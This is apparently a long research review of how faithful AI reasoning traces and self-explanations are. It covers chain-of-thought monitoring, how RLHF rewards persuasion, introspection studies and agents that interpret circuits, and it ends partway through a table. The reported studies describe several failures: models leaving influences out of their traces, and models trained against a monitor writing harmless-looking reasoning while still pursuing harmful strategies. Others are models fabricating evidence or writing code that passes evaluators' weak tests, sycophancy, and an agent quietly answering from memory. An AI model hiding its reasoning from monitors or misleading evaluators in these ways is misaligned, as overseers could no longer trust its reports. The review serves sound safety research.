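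All the hints in Young's study pointed to wrong answers, which may have made the traces look more faithful than they usually are. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025), who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to address it in writing, while a helpful hint fits that reasoning and needs no comment. If the asymmetry holds for other models, traces will be most informative about influences that conflict with a model's reasoning and least informative about those that support it. However, the experiment tested only one model on one kind of puzzle, and other work has not yet settled how general the pattern is.

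### Is it unfaithful to leave out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how researchers interpret these results, arguing that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since every explanation leaves out most of the computation. They also point out that a trace can pass the hint test by mentioning the one factor the researcher cares about, even if the rest of the reasoning is invented.

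They first reproduced the usual result on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. At least 80% of the traces failed the hint test, whatever the dataset or hint. Then they replaced each failed trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces, and the figure reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint, which shows that the models had been using traces that had failed the hint test.

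They also separated the two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. To measure the direct route, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the trace the model had written without it. To measure the route through the trace, they removed the hint from the prompt and pasted in the trace the model had written with the hint present. None of these pasted traces mentioned the hint, but they still pushed the model towards the hinted answer, often about as strongly as the hint itself did.

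This is good evidence that the traces helped produce the answers, but weaker evidence that they were faithful. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for C, and that case leads it to answer C, then every step in the case contributes to the answer, but the reader doesn't learn why the model argued for C and not B. By the conditions that Barez and colleagues set, the trace has causal relevance but is missing a critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test can't distinguish this trace from one the model never used. Someone repairing the model would want to know the difference, but for someone relying on the answer, the problem in both cases is that the trace omits the professor's influence.

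Their other main argument is that models will mention the hint if sampled enough times. They sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one in a batch of *k* traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% at 16 traces, but the other two small models stayed below 50%. With hints hidden in data tags or marked by black squares, more samples barely raised this probability for the small models.

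Any nonzero chance of a mention produces a rising curve. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Zaman and Srivastava take the curve as a sign of incompleteness because they think a model that was only occasionally faithful by chance would not produce it. A user normally sees one trace, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. The result suggests sampling many traces for an important question and looking for reasons that appear in only a few of them. However, the flat curves for the other hints show that sampling more traces does not always reveal more.

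The study's automated judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. These errors partly cancel out in the totals, but they make the label on any one trace unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that edit the trace or the model, using only traces with no hint-related words, and their findings held. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Young's results fit both positions, since the newer open models mention the hint in much more than 25% of cases but still omit it in a substantial minority.

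### When a model can't answer without the trace

Another defence of traces is that these tests use questions a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Copying a professor's answer takes no written steps, and the exam questions don't require many. Pan and colleagues report in their survey that written steps help mainly with mathematics and logic, and often make a negligible difference on knowledge-heavy exams such as MMLU. So a model can settle on an answer first and then write a trace to go with it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that past failures came from this situation. When a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the reasoning has to pass through the text, where anyone can read it.

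Pan and colleagues describe a proof that a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain step-by-step problems once the input is long enough. One such problem is parity, which asks whether a long string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. The proof shows only that the model needs somewhere to store its intermediate steps, and doesn't guarantee that a person could understand what the model writes.

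The argument matters because AI companies already rely on traces for oversight. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it is now typical for one AI agent to watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. For this purpose, a trace can be incomplete as long as it contains enough for the reader to notice trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, calls the method imperfect but promising, and warns that it may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan and colleagues, compared leading models and found most of them fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding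 that traces omitting a hint were longer. Both may be true, because comparing how much a model writes overall is different from comparing two of its traces on similar questions.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the defence directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted a trace as necessary only if the model gave the same answer less than 1% of the time when forced to answer at once, without written reasoning. This rules out the possibility that the model had already worked out the answer and wrote the trace to justify it.

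One of their tasks was a difficult medical diagnosis with many possible answers. To see whether a detail such as the patient's sex affected the diagnosis, they ran the model many times with the detail and many times without it. From the two rates they calculated the smallest share of answers that the detail must have influenced:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the detail − rate without it) ÷ rate with the detail

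Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in 60% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 15% of runs when it doesn't. Then sex must have influenced at least (60 − 15) ÷ 60, or 75%, of the correct answers. If only 30% of the correct answers come with a trace that mentions this influence, then at most 30 ÷ 75, or 40%, of the influenced answers do. These numbers are invented, but Bürger's team used the same calculation. It improves on a hint test with one run per condition, where a model might have switched answers by chance. However, it applies only to a whole set of traces and can't identify which ones are misleading.

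In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers found such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

Their explanation is that a model can need the trace to reach an answer without needing it for every influence on that answer. Suppose a model has to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units before it can interpret them, and can't do so without writing out the conversions. Once it has the converted values, it can take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network, without writing anything. The diagnosis then depends on the trace, but the effect of age doesn't have to pass through it. An influence can also slightly change many steps across the trace without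 being the subject of any of them, and Bürger's team found unmentioned influences even when they tested for cases like this.

A hospital checking whether a model treats men and women differently would learn almost nothing from these traces, although a patient's sex is often a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis and doctors don't always write it down either. As in the DeepSeek-R1 puzzles, the traces omitted an influence that helped the model reach the right answer.

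Bürger and colleagues accept part of the defence. Emmons's team had measured near-perfect detection on tasks that needed a trace, and Bürger's team think this is because the thing being detected itself required many consecutive steps of reasoning. They expect traces to be informative in such cases unless training has made the text misleading or illegible. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results better than simply dividing traces into necessary and unnecessary ones. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared ordinary models with models that do some of their reasoning in numbers instead of words, and tried to detect when each had relied on a hint. Their results are compatible with the hypothesis. Success depended less on whether the reasoning was in words than on the monitor's access to the model's internals and on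 the task, including whether the correct answer limits the kinds of reasoning that could support it.

### How much can models do without writing?

If traces are informative only about reasoning that a model can't do silently, their value depends on how much it can do silently. AISI measured this by having models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition mathematics student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model that AISI had tested before got past about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

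The minutes are estimates of difficulty for people, and they don't translate directly into steps inside a network. A problem might take a student 40 minutes because it calls for a trick that the model remembers from training. Even so, a rise from 6 to 40 on the same scale is large. OpenAI had reported that Astra was harder to monitor, and AISI's independent review confirmed it, according to The Stack, a technology news site. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

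These measurements reduce the set of tasks that Emmons's defence covers, but they don't refute it, because the defence was never that traces are always informative. Astra may be able to solve a problem without a written trace when an earlier model had to write out its reasoning, which could then be inspected. A 2025 result showing that traces were reliable on some task may therefore not apply to a 2026 model on the same task, and anyone relying on that result would need to check again whether the new model needs the trace.

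Agents now take on jobs that last for hours or days, and no model comes close to doing these without writing out its reasoning. Their traces will therefore continue to show a good deal about the overall plan. But a model may need only a moment of unwritten computation to make a small decision within a job, such as which of two results to believe or whether to go along with a user's guess. Bürger's diagnoses suggest that such a decision can shape the outcome without appearing in the trace, even when the trace contains thousands of words of reasoning that the job requires.

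Developers can recover some of the lost monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its traces are easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing power overall to do the same work.

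## Why do models give false accounts of their own workings, and can training fix it?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of unfaithful explanations: networks compute in parallel but write one word at a time, they learn to explain by imitating people, and developers reward explanations that graders find convincing. The evidence for these causes varies in quality. The causes also call for different remedies, since better training might stop a model from imitating people but can't easily remove a limit built into the network.

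### Parallel computation and sequential text

When a model divides 24 by 3, many of its parts work at once. Some may recall the answer as a fact, while others identify 24 as a multiple of 8. Barez and colleagues argue that a written explanation gives a single sequence of steps, so it can describe at most one of these routes and omits others that contributed.

A model may also have several routes to the same answer. In one test, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Other researchers have found that when they block one route inside a network, another can take over. So a written step may describe a real route even if removing the step doesn't change the answer.

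Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B. The argument also explains omissions better than falsehoods. Claude could have given a short, sequential and faithful account by writing that it estimated the size of 36 + 59 and worked out the last digit separately, so parallel computation doesn't explain why it described carrying the one instead.

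### Imitating human explanations

Imitation explains that case better, because Claude learned to explain addition from human explanations and separately learned to add. The case is the clearest direct evidence that imitation causes false accounts, but it is only one example.

If models give false accounts because they have never seen true ones, some training on true ones should help a lot. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that it did. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint. Its answer changed in about half the cases, but without training it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Its full prediction was right in 8.9% of cases before training and 83.4% after training on examples of its real behaviour.

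### A small model that learns to ignore its own steps

Imitation can also teach a model to write out steps that it doesn't use. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, showed this with tiny networks that they trained from scratch on two million lines of arithmetic. A typical line contains a problem, one step of working and an answer:

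2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around, so 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. The researchers corrupted some lines by putting a random number into the problem or in place of the first number in the step. They left the answer unchanged, so it still matched the original problem.

To test whether a trained network used its step, they edited the step, for example by changing 18 − 19 to 40 − 19. A network that relies on the step should now answer 21, while one that works directly from the problem should still answer 96.

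When few of the steps in the training data were corrupt, the networks relied on the steps they wrote. Above a threshold of corruption, they increasingly ignored them. Even on clean data, the networks could have ignored the steps, because solving the problem directly also always gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues think training favours the simpler rule, and getting the answer from the step takes one operation, while getting it from the problem takes two. When they made the problem harder to solve directly, the networks kept relying on the steps at higher levels of corruption.

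The length of training mattered too. With 1% of problems and 10% of steps corrupted, the network first relied on the step, then gave near-random answers whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and finally skipped the step. With the percentages reversed, it kept relying on the step.

So a network can become unfaithful without any incentive to please a grader or conceal something, because it learns to use whichever part of the text better predicts the answer. Human working often contains mistakes alongside a correct final answer, so large models might also learn to answer without relying on the written steps. But these networks had only three layers and wrote a single step, and Wang and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good outputs. Their experiment on shortcuts is also hard to interpret. They conclude that networks skip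 the step more often when a problem has an easy shortcut, but the measure they report was lower on those problems, which by their definition means less skipping.

### Training that rewards persuasion

Developers commonly refine chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing but wrong ones, this process rewards both.

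*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of RLHF on human evaluators. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. Another wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8 for the 9.4-point rise. Evaluators also accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 points for the answers and 18 for the programs.

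The students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the code-writing model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the students' own tests despite being partly wrong. The question-answering model learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were rushed. The evaluators also judged arguments for an answer, not accounts of how the model had reached it. The study is therefore better evidence that RLHF can reward persuasion than that it makes self-explanations false. A detector that was almost perfect at spotting deception that researchers had deliberately trained into a model did no better than chance here, which bears on the difference between confabulation and lying.

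Later work found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes a similar problem to rewarding models for changing someone's beliefs without specifying how they should do it.

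*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), an earlier paper by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, argues that reward models can encourage misleading explanations. If a developer wants a model to avoid some source of information, a reward model will favour responses that appear to avoid it over responses that openly use it. The model being trained can then earn the reward by using the source without mentioning it. Their remedy is to give the reward model information about what the answer depended on. Without such information, penalising bad reasoning can backfire. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers rewarded traces that looked harmless to a monitor, and models learned to write such traces while still carrying out harmful strategies.

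### The comparison with people

People also misreport the causes of their choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the real causes. The comparison is a useful warning against treating fluency as self-knowledge, but people guessing at their own reasons at least draw on experience of how people think, whereas a model that borrows human explanations applies them to a very different kind of system. Barez and colleagues add that developers can train a model, on purpose or by accident, to keep its objectives out of its words. Developers can also inspect a model's activations, but they have no right to inspect a person's thoughts. For both reasons, Barez and colleagues think it is fair to hold models to a higher standard.

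### Do models have access that outsiders lack?

You have privileged access to your own states if you can know them in a way that other people can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. For a language model, the test is whether it can describe itself better than an outsider with the same evidence.

Some apparent successes fail this test. In one study, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as well.

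Li and colleagues tested for privileged access by training copies of a model, and also other models, to answer questions about the original. They took the correct answers from experiments on its internals and inputs. Besides the questions about hints, they set two tasks:

- Describing features: the explainer receives a feature and has to say what kind of text activates it.
- Predicting interventions: the researchers replace an activation from a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether and how the output changes.

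A copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the interventions exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for a Llama model with the same training. The gap was wider on the questions about hints, at 83.4% against 58.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals.

Their results for describing the internals of Llama-3.1-8B make this less clear. Both scores below are out of 100. The second measures how well a description predicts where in a text the activation is strong.

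| Explainer | Match with reference labels for features | Prediction score for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3-8B explained the target about as well as a copy of the target did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did badly until Li and colleagues trained a conversion between its activations and the target's. They say that similarity between activations seems to predict how good the explanations are. On this evidence, any model with similar activations has the advantage, so "self-knowledge" is a misleading name for it.

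*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) calls the advantage a consequence of architecture, not evidence of introspection, because a model already uses its own system of representations, while another model has to translate them first. The paper doesn't test Li's tasks, but its argument fits the table well. It fits the hint questions less well, because those involve only text, with no activations to translate. On those questions, a copy of Qwen3-8B could answer without the hint and report the result, which would be useful for prediction but wouldn't require the copy to know why the original answers as it does.

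Singh and colleagues also tested two other kinds of evidence for introspection. The first came from an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into groups according to a model's own activations, showed the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Models did well, which seemed to require reading their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on a pattern in the activations that had nothing to do with meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the larger group.

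The other kind of evidence comes from an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added a condition that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too, and couldn't tell the two situations apart when given both as options. The models may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's version of Claude. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability.

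Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight models whether researchers had altered their computation, and none did better than chance, although the information needed to answer was present inside them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed activations while keeping the text fixed, and found that the changes caused the models' reports. The two studies used different tasks, so both may be right, and a model may be able to report some internal changes but not others.

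The best evidence that training can draw on self-knowledge is probably an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between things like condos for 100 imaginary people. Random weights determined how much each person cared about each attribute, and the training data included the choices but never the weights. When the researchers asked the model for the weights, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights driving its choices. GPT-4o without this training couldn't guess them. Training the model to report accurately raised the correlation to 0.74 on new kinds of choice, and also improved its reports of preferences the researchers had not instilled. The model may have been recalling a stored fact about its preferences without observing any particular decision,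 but such a report would still be useful for many purposes.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can't train a model to explain itself faithfully using a fixed set of correct explanations, because the right explanation depends on what that particular model does, and training changes that. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore computes the reward from the model's current behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its general description of itself matches its behaviour, for example when it handles a request involving discrimination the way it says it does.

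Fixed examples may still work better than this argument suggests. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models on explanations of their earlier behaviour, and also to keep behaving much as before. Their behaviour still shifted a little. Their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour that the examples described, which would not happen if the models had only memorised the examples.

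Another approach is to train a separate reporting channel. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) fine-tuned an "observer" onto an existing model to answer checkable questions about that model's behaviour. The observer did better than outside models trained on the same data, although the paper leaves open whether the observer was introspecting. The paper also recommends against using the observer's reports to train the original model, because the model might learn to evade the observer.

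### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts reward a reasoning trace when it helps a reader predict the model's answer to an altered question. In the main version of their method, the alteration is the removal of a cue, such as a professor's opinion:

1. The model answers a question with the cue and writes a trace. It also answers without the cue.
2. A second model reads the first trace and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
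3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the reader predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The model also misleads the reader if its trace attributes the answer to the cue when the cue made no difference, so it can't succeed by blaming the cue every time. The reward doesn't discourage using the cue. In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's donut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave other reasons. After training, it was just as sycophantic, but a reader could see this because it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer.

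Hase and Potts tested the method on questions about logic, ethics, law and general knowledge. They scored the reader on both catching the cue's influence and avoiding false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

For example, catching 50% and clearing 98% gives a score of 70%. Training gpt-oss-120b raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best attempt at simply asking for faithful reasoning by 25 points. The improvement carried over to cues the model had not seen in training, and training usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by only one or two points.

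The gains were much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different mineral. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points on logic questions and not at all on general knowledge. On law and one set of ethics questions, it rose because the model's answers became more predictable, and the traces contributed nothing to the improvement.

Cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect, also remained a problem. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

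Because the reward depends only on prediction, the model may have learned when to mention a cue without making the rest of the trace more faithful. The benefits of training with cues also didn't transfer to ordinary alterations, or vice versa. Hase and Potts suggest that developers may need a wide variety of training examples, but developers can't readily write examples for an influence nobody has thought of.

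## Can AI agents correctly explain the parts inside a neural network?

A model's explanations of itself are often unreliable, but a second AI system can study the model from outside, one part at a time. Researchers call this automated interpretability. At first, language models wrote short labels for single neurons. Agents now run their own experiments on the parts of a circuit, and their descriptions are often roughly right. However, an explanation that an agent guessed can get the same score on the usual metrics as one that it tested.

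### How a language model labels a neuron

A neuron is a single number in a layer's activation. GPT-2 XL, a small language model by current standards, has 307,200 of them, far too many for people to inspect by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label them all. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

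1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 reads these texts, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short label such as "days of the week".
2. Another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, sees the label and some test texts. It predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

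This is a prediction test like the ones for self-explanations, applied to a neuron instead of a whole model. Most labels did badly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even these describe only a correlation between the neuron and the text. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops would get the same label whether it prepares the model to capitalise the next word or counts sentences.

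In later work, researchers mostly label features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They find features by training a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks each activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. They then label and score the features in much the same way as neurons.

### How a wrong label can score well

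Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how the score can miss a serious mistake. The score used ten texts: five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The first five contain "2000", so the label predicts them well. Only a text containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

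Huang and colleagues therefore built tests from the labels. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that each label covers. Only 64% of these activated the neuron. They also collected text that activated each neuron, and the labels covered only half of it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence containing "Wednesday" but not to one containing "Thursday". It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these high-scoring labels, a higher GPT-4 score didn't predict a better result on the new tests.

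The researchers also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for 2000 while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran interventions like this on groups of neurons with similar labels. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better. Some neurons therefore did affect the output, but the labels did not identify them well.

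An accurate label can also reveal little about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced models' learned parameters with random numbers and labelled the features of the randomized networks. In many settings, these labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, particularly when the models were large. The randomized networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. "The word 'river'" might be a good label for such a feature, but a high average score for labels like this is not evidence that anyone has found the model's reasoning.

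The test's design can also inflate the score. In fuzzing, a version that needs less compute, the scorer reads a label and some passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 such tests of GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public database of features and labels. The decoy passages averaged 3.6 marks, and the genuine ones averaged 1.9. A rule that counted marks and ignored both the label and the text was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had done the scoring. The rule used information about how many marks the decoys carried, but a version without this information was still right 90.5% of the time.

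This doesn't mean the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the cue, the accuracy of the one original scorer available for retesting hardly changed, and Chen found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. But an accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can do better. Shuffling the labels among features is more informative. With one commercial scorer, Jev, the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So the labels contain information about the features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the features' behaviour unexplained.

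### An agent that experiments on circuits

Reading a fixed set of texts isn't enough to determine how a neuron affects the rest of the network. An agent might do better, because it can choose its own experiments and intervene on the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already explained.

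The best known of these circuits identifies who receives something. In "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. According to the published explanation, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

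The agent received the list of parts in each circuit but not their roles. It studied one part at a time, mainly with three tools:

- Attention patterns show which earlier words a head draws on.
- The logit lens converts a part's output into the words it makes more likely.
- Activation patching replaces a part's output with its output on a different sentence, and measures the change in the model's prediction. This is an intervention, so it can provide evidence of cause and effect.

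In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job.

In one run, the agent studied a name mover head. It saw that the head attended to "Joseph" when Gregory was giving something, then tried new sentences about talking and listening, with three people, or with the names in a different order. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that name as the recipient, which agrees with the head's published role. But it also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which its experiments could not have tested. Its report presented both the sound conclusion and this speculation confidently.

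To score the agent, Haklay and colleagues gave each of its explanations to GPT-5, along with the published descriptions of all the groups in that circuit. GPT-5 picked the closest match, and the explanation counted as correct if the part belonged to that group in the original paper. One circuit has only two groups, so random picks there would be right half the time. The researchers also measured how well the agent's groups matched the published groups, which didn't need a judge.

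For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and had it describe each part in a single pass. The agent did no better overall. Both approaches came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. They still think the agent has an advantage that their scoring ignored, because it can refine and test its ideas. That is plausible, since two explanations can match the published one equally well when only one has passed a serious test. In that case, a user can't tell from the score which one to trust.

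### Problems with the answer key

The published explanations were an unreliable standard. One study had described a head in Pythia-160M, another small model, as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The original study had examined one type of sentence, so the label may fit better there, but it is inaccurate as a general description of the head.

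Another circuit keeps track of which object is in which box. According to its published explanation, the circuit includes 40 "value fetcher" heads that attend to the correct object and copy it into the answer. In a test on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of cases, and one did so in 2%. An agent would probably lose marks for describing that head accurately, and would gain them by repeating the published description.

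An agent can also match the answer key without learning anything from its experiments. When asked directly about the circuit for Mary and John, Claude listed the heads by layer and number and gave their roles from memory. During the analysis, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it was relying on memory. Claude did not recognise the box circuit by name, but it guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one.

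To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results for the Mary and John circuit with shuffled versions of the same results. Performance fell substantially once shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude was using the evidence and not relying on memory alone. Below that level, performance hardly fell. The experiment can't show whether Claude was then filling the gaps from memory or finding the real pattern despite the shuffled data.

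### Swapping parts that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. They separately swapped the weights that determine which words a head attends to and the weights that determine what it copies. They measured the distance between two heads as the average change in the model's next-word predictions over 40 examples.

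They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. For a single head, the score is

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a head is at a distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other one, it scores 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows average scores for the five circuits they tested this way.

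| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems beat random grouping but usually did worse than the human researchers, whose groups also scored low. Either the heads in those groups are less alike than the group names imply, or swapping is a crude test, since two heads in different layers might do the same job but work with differently encoded information. The test also measures only the grouping, so ten interchangeable heads could score well even if they all carried the same wrong description. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, which seems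 fair.

### Good hypotheses, weak tests

Another way to avoid the answer-key problem is to build networks whose workings are known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks derived from short programs, with 163 parts in total. One network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so for the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One part detects each "x" and another computes the running fraction. The program shows what each part does, and the agent is unlikely to have read about the network.

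Their agent, HyVE, observes a part, proposes a hypothesis, and writes and runs code to test it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. For a sample of 17 parts, people also rated how well the agents' planned tests would check their hypotheses.

| Model | Type of part identified | Network's task identified | Quality of planned tests (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error |
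|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
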